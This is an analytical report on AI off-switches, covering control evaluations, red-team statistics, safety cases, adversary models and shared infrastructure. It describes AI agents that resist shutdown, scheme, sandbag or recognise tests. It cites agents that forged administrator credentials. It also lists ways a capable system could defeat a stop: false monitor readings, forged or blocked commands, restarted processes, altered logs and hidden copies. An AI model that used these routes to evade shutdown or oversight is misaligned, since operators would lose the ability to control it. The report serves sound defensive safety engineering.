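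Each of the four explanations also implies that resistance should be more common in an emergency stop than in a scheduled drill. A drill is routine, and it often stops an idle agent with a message carefully worded in advance. An emergency stop usually interrupts unfinished work, so a habit of finishing tasks would show. It may also conflict with instructions written without an emergency in mind. It is dramatic, which encourages role-play, and it may be permanent, which would matter to a system that valued its own survival. A long record of successful drills will therefore make *a* look smaller than it is.

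Clear wording, a signature check and a routine tone are easy to add and reduce resistance in most of the experiments, so an operator should use them. They work by making the model more likely to comply, but to reduce *q*, the designer has to make sure the stop works even when the model resists.

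## What can a test that assumes subversion show?

Engineers can estimate *q*, the chance that an attempt to defeat the stop succeeds, by having testers try to defeat it. In an AI control evaluation, testers assume that the model will try to defeat its safeguards, take the model's role as well as they can, and record how often they succeed. Engineers can't work out *q* from data on worn relays, and they can't safely wait to count real attempts.

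Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents control evaluations as an extension of red teaming. AI companies already use red teams, groups of testers who pose as malicious users of a model to see how much harm they can cause with it. In a control evaluation, the red team trains or prompts the model itself to attempt some harm, or a harmless stand-in for it.

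### Taking the motive for granted

"Scheming" is the usual word for an AI system that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from it into three probabilities, which they multiply:

- the chance that the system is capable of scheming
- the chance that it will scheme, if it can
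- the chance that it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it does

A control evaluation treats the first two as certain and tests only the third. In the earlier formula, this means setting *a* to 1 and measuring *q*, so the developer doesn't have to predict whether the next model will resist.

A test that assumes subversion also needs far less testing, because a red team attacks at every opportunity instead of waiting for the system to misbehave. Balesni and colleagues describe a system that misbehaves on only one good opportunity in 10,000. Testers who offered it 300 opportunities and watched would have about a 3% chance of catching it, and they would need about 30,000 to raise that to 95%. Yet if a company's agents together met 10,000 such opportunities a day, there would be one case of misbehavior a day on average.

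Balesni and colleagues suggest organising the work as a contest. A blue team describes the safeguards and argues that they would hold. A red team names something it expects to break and proposes a test. A judge decides whether the breach would matter and whether the test is fair, then weighs the result. If the safeguard fails, the blue team changes it and the contest resumes, until the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts. The red team can reopen the contest after deployment. As of 2024, nobody had tried this process extensively.

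To test an off-switch, the red team might try to violate the first section's requirement that every process belonging to a flagged agent end within 60 seconds. The red team wins if any of those processes is still running after that, whatever method it used.

The developer should set *q* to the success rate of the red team's best strategy. Suppose the red team tries ten strategies equally often, and nine never work but the tenth works half the time. The average success rate is 5%, but a real adversary that knew about the tenth strategy would use only that one, so *q* should be 50%.

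### Two claims about one switch

An integrity claim and a control evaluation can both describe the same off-switch, but they have little else in common.

| | Integrity claim (SIL) | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Failures have no aim, and demands arrive independently of them | The AI system tries to defeat the stop, and the testers are at least as good at it |
| What it measures | The chance that the stop has failed when a demand arrives | The success rate of the best attack anyone found |
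| What counts as evidence | Failure records, proof tests, and proof that the designers followed the standard | Failed attempts by a capable red team, with a full record of what it tried |
| What the result depends on | Failure rates, the common-cause share β, and how much the proof test covers | The red team's skill, access and incentives, and how closely the test resembles real use |
| When it expires | When parts wear out, or somebody modifies the equipment or its use | When the model, its tools or the safeguards change, or somebody finds a new attack |

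Neither claim can replace the other. A red team normally attacks a working switch, so even if every attack fails, a channel could still fail in service and go unnoticed for months. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives no information about *q*.

The last row of the table causes the most trouble in practice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the operator can't freeze the configuration that the testers examined. Safeguards can also weaken even if nobody changes them. Balesni and colleagues note that human reviewers grow less vigilant after a long quiet period, and that a scheming system might learn how its safeguards work and adapt. They recommend regular simulated attacks, which would serve roughly the same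 purpose as proof tests for hardware.

### What a run of failed attempts proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance drops to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 attempts without a success, the bound is 0.99%. If *q* were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such series would contain no successes. The same calculation applies to faults. If an off-switch works on 300 randomly chosen occasions, its PFD is probably below 1%, the upper limit of the SIL 2 range.

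The two-channel off-switch in the earlier example had a PFD of 0.00024. SIL 3 requires a PFD below 0.001, which leaves 0.00076 for the attack term *a*·*q*. If *a* is 0.1, *q* has to be below 0.76%. The red team would have to fail about 390 times in a row to show this with 95% confidence.

| *a* | Highest *q* that keeps the total within SIL 3 | Failed attempts in a row needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
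| 0.01 | 7.6% | about 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.76% | about 390 |
| 0.83 | 0.091% | about 3,300 |
| 1 | 0.076% | about 4,000 |

The third row uses the value of *a* from the illustration in which the system resisted five out of six emergency stops. A developer who assumes that *a* is 0.1 instead of 1 needs about 3,600 fewer attempts, but has no comparable body of evidence for that assumption. Readers of such a claim should ask where the value of *a* came from before they ask about the red team.

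If exactly one attempt succeeded, the red team would need about 625 attempts in total to keep the bound at 0.76%. In practice the developer would fix the weakness, and the count should then restart from zero, because the earlier attempts tested a different safeguard.

Repeatedly fixing and retesting a safeguard raises the chance that an inadequate version passes by luck. A safeguard with a true *q* of 1% fails the requirement but has about a 2% chance of surviving 390 attempts. If a developer tests ten successive versions, each with a *q* of 1%, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes. Readers can't see this from a report that mentions only the final clean series, so the developer needs to publish the failed rounds as well.

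### When 390 attempts amount to 13

The bound assumes that attempts are independent, but red teams usually try an idea and then vary its details. Suppose 390 attempts consist of 13 ideas with 30 variations each, and the variations of an idea always succeed or fail together. The team has then run only 13 independent trials, and the upper bound on *q* is 21%, far above the 0.76% that the developer needs.

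The attempts must also resemble those of the real adversary. A bound of 0.76% applies only to the strategy, or mixture of strategies, that the red team used, and no number of attempts extends it to a strategy the team never thought of. Establishing the same bound for each of ten strategies takes 390 failed attempts per strategy, or 3,900 in all.

Everything therefore rests on the testers being better at this than the AI system. Balesni and colleagues say so plainly, and add that they know of no reliable way to show it. They do give reasons to think it plausible:

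- Testers can learn from failed attempts, whereas a deployed system would probably get caught after its first.
- They can use information that the system lacks, such as the company's security procedures.
- They can have tools that the system doesn't have.
- They can get help from weaker AI systems that they trust.

The first of these has become less convincing since 2024. It assumes that agents learn nothing from one another's failures, but the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in could communicate. If agents can share what they learn, a caught attempt may still help the others.

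*Safety Cases* (2024), a framework by Clymer and colleagues, asks for slightly less. The red team should be competitive with the AI system, and a margin of safety should cover what the team missed. In capability tests, developers can demonstrate a margin by giving the model easier versions of a dangerous task. If the model fails even those, it is probably some way from being able to do the real task. For an off-switch, developers could demonstrate a similar margin by giving the red team advantages that no deployed model should have and finding that the team still fails. How strong an adversary the team should imitate is a separate design decision.

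The testers also have to want to find flaws. Red-team members who own shares in the company lose money when a launch is delayed. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying testers partly for the flaws they find, keeping their pay independent of the company's success, and bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. They regard setting the right incentives as an open problem.

### Systems that recognise a test

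A system that would sabotage a real stop, but recognises every test and behaves well in it, would pass 300 tests out of 300. So would a harmless system. Since the result is equally likely in both cases, it gives the engineer no reason to become more or less suspicious that the system is deceptive.

Trials give weaker evidence when the system recognises some of them as tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests and holds back in those, the observed success rate is (1 − *r*)*q*, so the engineer has to divide the bound by 1 − *r*. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1% if the system recognises none of them, 2% if it recognises half, and 10% if it recognises nine tenths. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 99%, and the trials provide almost no evidence.

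The value of *r* is hard to measure. Asking the model isn't enough, because its answer to "is this a test?" doesn't reveal whether it had noticed during the original task (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). Other measures disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring recognition in open models, whose internals researchers can inspect, and found that the scores barely correlated. A model might behave differently in a test without saying that it has noticed one, or say so without behaving differently. The effect of recognition also varies between models. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of being in a test, safety-relevant behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions (cited in *A Model Organism*).

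*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends that developers rewrite test material in the style of real use, vary the templates, and include control cases that should make no difference. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its sense of being tested, then check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. These methods can expose a model that acts differently under test, but they don't yet provide a usable value of *r* for the formula.

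Control evaluations suffer less from this than tests that wait to see whether a model misbehaves, because the testers have told or trained the model to attack. The model's awareness of the test matters only if it then attacks half-heartedly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and Balesni and colleagues make its absence a condition of any control argument. A red team that relies on people for part of the attack is less exposed to sandbagging than one that leaves everything to the model.

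### A safety case under outside review

Developers usually present evidence of this kind in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan quote this definition.

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. This kind of argument, closely related to the control argument, holds that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind argues that an AI system would need both situational awareness (a grasp of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm covertly, and that tests show Gemini lacks the combination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warned in 2025 that such arguments might soon stop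 applying as models become more capable, and that a developer would then have to rely on safeguards instead.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of the Gemini case by six outside reviewers, which took about four person-months. The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit. They ask whether each test result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They find that Gemini's poor scores moderately support the claim that it isn't very stealthy in the tasks DeepMind set, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth that matters in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. For much the same reason, the reviewers declined to publish numerical scores.

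They also dispute the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both failures came through a privileged route into live systems when ordinary checks failed, and nobody was hiding anything. A team that tested an off-switch only against hidden subversion would miss an agent that does its damage openly, before anyone can decide to stop it.

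The reviewers point out that DeepMind's safety case could expire because of the developer's own work. The case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and the developer is actively working to add some of them, since they make a product more useful. The reviewers say the case should state what behaviour would make it invalid, a condition that valve makers don't have to write about their own research.

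### The dispute over frontier AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety engineers at the University of York, argues that AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation to justify using them for AI, but leave out most of the methods behind that record. If none of those methods carries over, the record is no reason to use safety cases for AI.

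Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the focus on the moment of release. They think too much of the field has followed Clymer and colleagues, who tie a safety case to a particular period of deployment. In their account, a developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and calls it safe. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument for safety. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss the rest of the life cycle, but find the discussion brief.

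Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis by Clymer and colleagues thin. It defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and they ask when a badly specified goal, which everyone agrees is a hazard, starts to meet that definition, and who decides. They would list the hazards, try to eliminate each one, reduce the risk of those that remain, and record who has accepted the risk that is left. A developer who did this for an off-switch would have to ask who updates the list of data centres, which a red team might never ask.

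Their proposals include safety integrity levels (SILs). They see a possible counterpart in the capability levels that AI companies already use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and think equivalent standards could help despite long-standing doubts about SILs. The resemblance is weaker than they suggest, because a capability level grades how dangerous a model is, while a SIL grades how dependable a particular protection is. A model at the highest capability level could still have a very poor off-switch.

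The builders' best answer is that ordinary assurance makes no provision for a system that can deceive its examiners, as a boiler cannot. The first threat Balesni and colleagues list is a system that deliberately underperforms in tests and so earns a lower danger rating than it deserves. They wrote before the York criticism appeared, but their point is the natural reply to it. Lee and colleagues also find traditional assurance insufficient for AI, but because developers discover a model's abilities only after training it and often have no agreed right answer to test against. Khlaaf (2023), a safety specialist who doesn't advocate the AI researchers' methods, concedes a similar point in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so rigorous development alone won't give the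 assurance it gives for conventional software.

Feakins and colleagues do treat deception as a hazard. One of the two hazardous events in their worked example is a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and they call for controls on both events during development, at deployment and afterwards. But one example they give of risk reduction is a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The same drop could occur if the model had only become better at recognising tests. The builders are right on this point, and recording the figure in a hazard log wouldn't make it more reliable.

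The York group is right that hazard analysis is also needed. Balesni and colleagues require an analysis that uncovers every unacceptable outcome before any red team starts work. This is hazard analysis, and control evaluations contain no method for doing it. An off-switch needs both the safety engineers' list of what could go wrong and the red team's distrust of every favourable result, including results that the AI system helped to produce. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found this when they drafted a safety case for a fictional robotics company whose coding agent might scheme. They concluded that an attack on the assurance process itself is one way harm could arise.

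Their draft also relied on the company being able to shut the agent down, which raised three timing problems. Time passes between detection and response, the agent may grow more capable while the claim still applies, and code it wrote earlier may already be in shipped products, where stopping the agent won't remove it.

### Two bodies of research on agents

Research on AI agents is divided in the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car making to define twelve metrics, and applies them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and how much harm its failures do. For example, if an agent completes a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p*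 − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and so does one that fails four times in five, because the metric measures only repeatability.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Most coped well with injected technical faults such as tool errors, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Reliability matters for any off-switch that relies on an AI monitor to notice trouble, because an erratic monitor raises the PFD. However, the experiments were far too small to estimate a PFD. The researchers ran each task five times, and five successes in a row leave an upper bound of 45% on that task's failure rate.

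Rabanser and colleagues limit their work to natural variation and accidental faults, excluding deliberate attack. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. A monitor that reliably protected another agent would look dependable by their metrics.

In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on checking AI agents and similar autonomous systems to measure how far work on functional safety has separated from work on adversarial security. Of the 61 papers mainly about safety, 23 dealt with functional safety, 29 with adversarial security and 9 with both. The two groups use different threat models, standards, methods and forms of argument, so that "coverage in one is not coverage in the other". That conclusion is a judgement about the methods, and the counts show only that few of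 the papers dealt with both.

Three of the functional-safety papers contributed a structured assurance argument, but none of the 38 papers on attack did. This overstates the contrast a little, because Mirto and colleagues filed papers whose main product was such an argument under regulation, where they found 20. A single reviewer selected the papers, and the counts measure volume rather than quality. Only 14 of the 262 papers were mainly about whether a result remains valid after the system changes. An agent's memory, tools and surroundings can all change, so a claim can go out of date even if the agent never fails the test it passed at release.

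Mirto and colleagues also do not assume that defences from the two fields work together. An engineer might show that an agent stops safely when a tool fails, and a red team might show that the same agent resists malicious instructions, but neither has tested what the agent does when a malicious instruction arrives while the tool is down.

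## How strong an adversary should the designer assume?

Before a red team can attack an off-switch, someone has to decide what kind of adversary the team should imitate. No off-switch could withstand the worst possible adversary, one with unlimited access and skill. It could feed the monitor false readings, persuade the engineer on duty that the alarm is a mistake, block the stop command, or rewrite the code that ends processes. It could also report that everything has halted while a copy runs on a computer the operator doesn't own.

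A claim that a stop "works in the worst case" is therefore either false or missing a limit. To be testable, the claim has to state what the adversary can reach, know and do. The example used earlier was that every process belonging to a flagged agent ends within 60 seconds. A full claim might add that:

- the agent can run code in its own workspace and use the company's code repository, but it can't log in to the monitor, the stop service or the power controller
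- it knows how the off-switch works, but not the keys that sign stop commands
- it can run up to 50 copies of itself for a week, with the level of skill that testers measured on a stated date

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key, and cryptographers have followed this rule since. The rule also suits AI systems, because the off-switch's documentation may have been in the model's training data.

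The designer should assume a limit on how many attempts the adversary can make, as well as on what else it can do. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. Fifty copies of an agent that each try 20 times before anyone notices make 1,000 attempts, so a safety claim that holds for a single agent may fail badly for the group.

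A safety claim is likely to last longer the more it rests on limits to the AI's access rather than its skill. The designer can enforce limits on access and check them by inspecting accounts and network routes. A limit on skill comes from measuring someone else's product, and it changes when the product does.

### Four grades of attacker

Security engineers in industry grade attackers with IEC 62443, the series to which IEC 61508 refers designers for guidance on attacks. A European draft amendment of March 2026 to IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), the part of the series on components, bases its four security levels on these attackers:

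| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

A component gets a separate level in each of seven areas, including authentication, system integrity and timely response to events. An off-switch could therefore be at level 3 for authentication and level 1 for response.

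Parts of this scheme suit an AI agent. The draft counts software processes as users, alongside people and devices, so an agent needs an identity and fixed privileges just as an employee does. It also notes that security testers with login credentials can find more weaknesses than testers without them. An AI agent usually has credentials, so its off-switch needs testing by people who have them too.

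The grades themselves fit AI agents less well. Means, resources, skills and motivation rise together in the table, as they tend to among people. An AI agent can combine expert skill with a budget of a few hundred dollars. It may also have no hostile motive, if it keeps running only because it misread an instruction. Such an agent belongs at level 4 by its means and skills, level 2 by its resources and level 1 by its motivation. Grading it by its highest attribute is the cautious choice, but that puts nearly every capable agent at level 4, so the scale no longer separates them.

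The designer also can't derive *q*, the chance that an attempt to defeat the stop succeeds, from a security level. The draft defines a level as a set of measures that supports "a degree of risk reduction" and gives no success rate for any attacker.

### The attacker a nuclear site must withstand

Nuclear regulators are more specific. They write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, in 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, can enter at several points at once, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from somebody inside. It also covers vehicle bombs, cyber attacks and an insider threat. The Commission does not publish some details, such as the number of attackers. At least once every three years, it stages a mock attack on each nuclear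 power plant to test the guards.

The description also limits the operator's duty. Under another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, the operator doesn't have to design the plant against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, and can leave that defence to the state.

A design basis threat for an AI off-switch might describe the strongest model the company runs trying to prevent its own shutdown. The model would have all the permissions of its normal job, as many copies as the company's computers can hold, and unwitting help from one careless employee. The document might exclude a foreign intelligence service that wanted to keep a hijacked model running. It would then have to name who deals with that case, and a developer's own safety claim can easily leave that information out.

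Such a description fits an AI system better than the four grades do, because it can include inside access and doesn't tie skill to money or motive. But none of the stop laws described earlier gives a regulator the job of writing one. If developers write their own, they will have an incentive to describe an adversary that their off-switch can already defeat.

The document is also harder for an AI developer to keep secret than for a nuclear operator, which can lock its copy in a safe. The developer may keep its copy on a system that its agents can search, and an agent that found it would learn which attacks nobody had prepared for.

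The biggest difficulty is keeping the description of the adversary up to date. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took until April 2003 to order nuclear plants to prepare for a stronger threat, and until 2007 to finish the formal rule. Human attackers did not become several times more skilled during those years, but AI developers release new models every few months, so a description that took even a year to agree on would be out of date by the time it was finished.

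### Is the worst case the only prudent assumption?

Some researchers think worst-case analysis is the only prudent kind for a system that might be working against its operator. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety researchers have to bound the worst outcome, whereas most AI research reports average performance. On this view, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule those cases out.

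The argument is strong when an adversary can search for flaws. If a stop service fails on one input in a million, a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing the flaw, but a capable system that read the service's code might find it in an afternoon.

Navaie goes further and suggests that a clean test result may itself be evidence of deception. This overstates the case, because a harmless system would also pass. Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests can fully assure a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs have no practical limit. The modest alternative is a record that outsiders can check and challenge, much as clinical trials improve medicine without covering every patient.

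Researchers don't often meet even that standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found four that reported worst-case or adversarial results and none that cited independent verification of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but the lack of outside checks is still a bad sign.

The first objection to worst-case analysis is that nobody can finish it. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) counts an AI system as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input. Yao argues that this check is coNP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general method. For example, a program whose behaviour depends on 50 yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations of them, and testing them all at a million a second would take 36 years. Yao concludes that developers have to limit what their systems can do,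 accept a risk that they can't rule out, or invent safety methods that don't check behaviour against a specification.

The difficulty of worst-case analysis matters less for off-switches than for models, because the designer of an off-switch only has to show that the stop works, which is a much smaller task than showing that the model is harmless. A problem that is hard in general can also have easy cases. A halting mechanism that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, and a technician could test them all in a day. Worst-case analysis is feasible for that part of the shutdown chain, though not for an AI monitor that reads free text.

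The more practical objection is that work on exotic attacks takes time away from ordinary faults. In the earlier example, engineers who dismiss one genuine alert in twenty add 0.05 to the chance of a failed stop. If *a*, the chance that something is resisting the stop, is 0.1 and *q* is also 0.1, the attack term *a*·*q* is only 0.01, and the company would do better to train its engineers. If *a* is 0.83, as in the earlier illustration, the attack term with the same *q* is 0.083, and the company would do better to work on the attacks first.

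Experience with human attackers gives this side some support. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a trade association's summary of the 2026 review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that most successful attacks among 337 incidents still exploited familiar weaknesses. The centre observed attackers using AI in real attacks, but none of that use had produced a new class of attack. However, attackers use familiar weaknesses because so many organisations leave them open, and we can't tell from the figures what the same attackers would do against a site that had closed them. The incidents also came from outsiders, who could move on to an easier target, whereas an AI system trying to avoid shutdown has only its own off-switch to target.

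Some of the work that protects an off-switch against random faults also protects it against a hostile system. An engineer who dismisses genuine alerts may fail to stop the system after a random fault, and a hostile system could exploit the same mistake, so better training reduces both risks. Some defences against a hostile system, however, make the off-switch less reliable. A stop command that needs a signed certificate is harder to forge, but it fails if the certificate has expired.

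Control evaluations assume the worst about the system's intent but credit it with only the skill that testers have measured, plus a margin. This is reasonable because developers can measure skill much better than intent. A model can hide an aim indefinitely without performing any worse, but to hide a skill it must perform below its ability, and testers can look for that with methods such as extra training and larger budgets.

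An off-switch designer who can't show that the agent lacks a skill should assume that the agent has it. OpenAI followed a similar rule with its Astra model before release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Preliminary tests didn't establish that Astra had reached this level, but they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI therefore scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls to suit a model with those abilities.

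This middle option is the most workable of the three, provided the designer still analyses the small, simple parts for the worst case. Its weakness is that the whole claim depends on a measurement that may soon be out of date.

### How quickly a capability limit expires

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a simulated company network that the institute had expected to hold for much longer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

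Models have passed earlier limits too. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level security tasks. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

A designer can estimate how long a margin will last. The institute measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose that defeating an off-switch would take an expert 40 hours, and that the best model can handle tasks of 10 hours. The margin *m* is then 4, and with a doubling time *d* it lasts

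*d* × log₂(*m*)

which is two doublings.

| Margin today | Lasts, at 8 months per doubling | Lasts, at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9.4 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 16 months |

A margin that looked sufficient for more than a year needed review within the year according to an estimate made three months later. Later models also exceeded the faster trend in that second estimate.

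Even the last column overstates how much time the designer has. It gives the time until a model can do the task four times in five, but an off-switch can become inadequate at a much lower success rate. In the earlier SIL 3 example with *a* at 0.1, *q* had to stay below 0.76%, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts already breaks the requirement. AISI also calls these task lengths inexact predictors, because AI systems struggle with some jobs that people do quickly, yet easily finish others that people find hard.

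A score of zero on the hardest tests can also mislead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any challenge in the top tier of one test suite. In the tier below, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and in the easiest tier it rose from 14% to 63%. A designer whose claim depends on that zero should watch the lower tiers, where progress appears first.

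The limit can also become outdated without a change in the model's name. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI had tested before release, and it was the first model to complete both of two simulated attacks. More computing power can have a similar effect. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing during a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If testers allow an agent one hour of computing and the operator later allows it a week, the testers have measured a weaker adversary than the one in service.

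### When a new model replaces the one assumed

Suppose a company wants to move its agents from model A to model B. The relays and power controllers would stay the same, so the two-channel probability of failure on demand would still be 0.00024. But the company would need to reassess almost everything it has claimed about the adversary.

The designer should check access first because it is the easiest part to check. New models often come with new tools, accounts or network connections, and any of these could give the agent a route to the monitor or the stop service. The designer should then consider what model B knows. Its training data is probably more recent than model A's, so it may include the off-switch's manual, news of earlier incidents and published red-team reports on model A. The designer should assume that model B knows every publicly described attack.

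Testers then measure model B's skill, giving it at least as much computing power as it will have in service. If the company set *a* below 1 because model A rarely resisted being stopped, it also has to measure how often model B resists, since resistance differs widely between models.

The time limit may also need to be shorter for a faster model. If model B works three times as fast as model A, it can do in 20 seconds what model A did in a minute, so a 60-second limit that kept the harm tolerable for model A would have to fall to about 20 seconds. Waiting several minutes for an engineer to decide would also allow more harm.

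The monitor needs new tests because its miss rate was measured on model A. If the company upgrades both the agent and the monitor to model B, the two may share blind spots.

Finally, the red team resumes testing. It should first repeat every attack that ever succeeded against an earlier version, because these are quick to run and a single success is conclusive. After that, the count of failed attempts normally restarts from zero. At two hours per attempt, the 390 consecutive failures in the earlier example take 780 hours, or about four weeks for five testers. A company that changed models every month would finish collecting the evidence at about the time the next model made it out of date.

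If the red team attacked the off-switch with more skill, access and information than model A had, the company may be able to avoid repeating much of the testing for model B. The earlier test results still apply if model B's measured skill and access are below the level the red team used. The company should therefore define the adversary by its measured abilities rather than by a model's name, and it should keep model B on reduced permissions until the comparison is complete.

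Other industries have the same mismatch between equipment and software. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe military platforms whose hardware lasts for decades while their AI models may need updates within hours. They propose incremental certification, in which engineers re-examine only what an update has affected, but do not expect a demonstration until 2027–2029.

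Outside attackers can become more capable even if the operator keeps model A. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, let attackers work without the developer's monitoring. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, an operator that keeps model A will still have to review its assumptions about outside attackers roughly twice a year.

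## Which design rules for stopping still hold?

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for refineries and power stations mostly follow six rules:

- Keep the protective system separate from the ordinary controls.
- Make the equipment go to its safe state when it loses power or signal.
- Provide more than one way to stop.
- Build those ways from different technologies.
- End the chain with a simple device that nobody can reprogram.
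- Test the whole chain regularly.

The six rules come from experience with faults, but all are still worth following when the AI system may be the adversary. Separation and stopping on loss of signal keep most of their value, while redundancy and proof tests lose most of theirs unless the designer changes how they work.

### A fleet that shares parts with its off-switch

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI coding agents in one data centre. Each agent is a program on a worker machine, with a task, tools and passwords. The program calls a model on a separate group of machines, the inference servers, to decide each step. A scheduler starts and ends programs across the worker machines. Another AI model, the monitor, reads the agents' logs. When it raises an alarm about an agent, a stop service sends the scheduler a command to end that agent's program.

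This off-switch depends on much of the same equipment as the agents.

| Shared part | What agents use it for | What the off-switch uses it for | What an agent in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | Getting access to tools | Proving that a stop command is genuine | Forge commands or lock out the engineers |
| Network | Fetching software and sending results | Carrying alarms and commands | Block or delay them |
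| Scheduler | Starting helper agents | Ending programs | Restart whatever the stop service ends |
| Log store | Recording their work | Giving the monitor its evidence | Delete or change the evidence |
| Code repository | Changing the company's software | Holding the stop script | Change the script |

Agents have taken over services like these. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its agents gained administrator access to a shared software store in June and used the store's signing key to forge administrator credentials in July. By 19 July they also had administrator access to a research cluster run by Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across many machines. The agents could then have interfered with any off-switch that relied on that cluster to end programs.

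Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dependencies. It treats accidents as failures of control, so it can find dangers in a system whose parts all work. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They derived three requirements for stopping:

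- No technical or operational dependency may prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any time.
- If such a dependency appears, the company must detect it and restore the ability to stop before the AI system takes any more safety-relevant actions.
- If the company couldn't stop the system and suffered losses, it must stop or isolate the system by another route, such as cutting off its network or revoking its credentials, and remove the dependency before using the system again.

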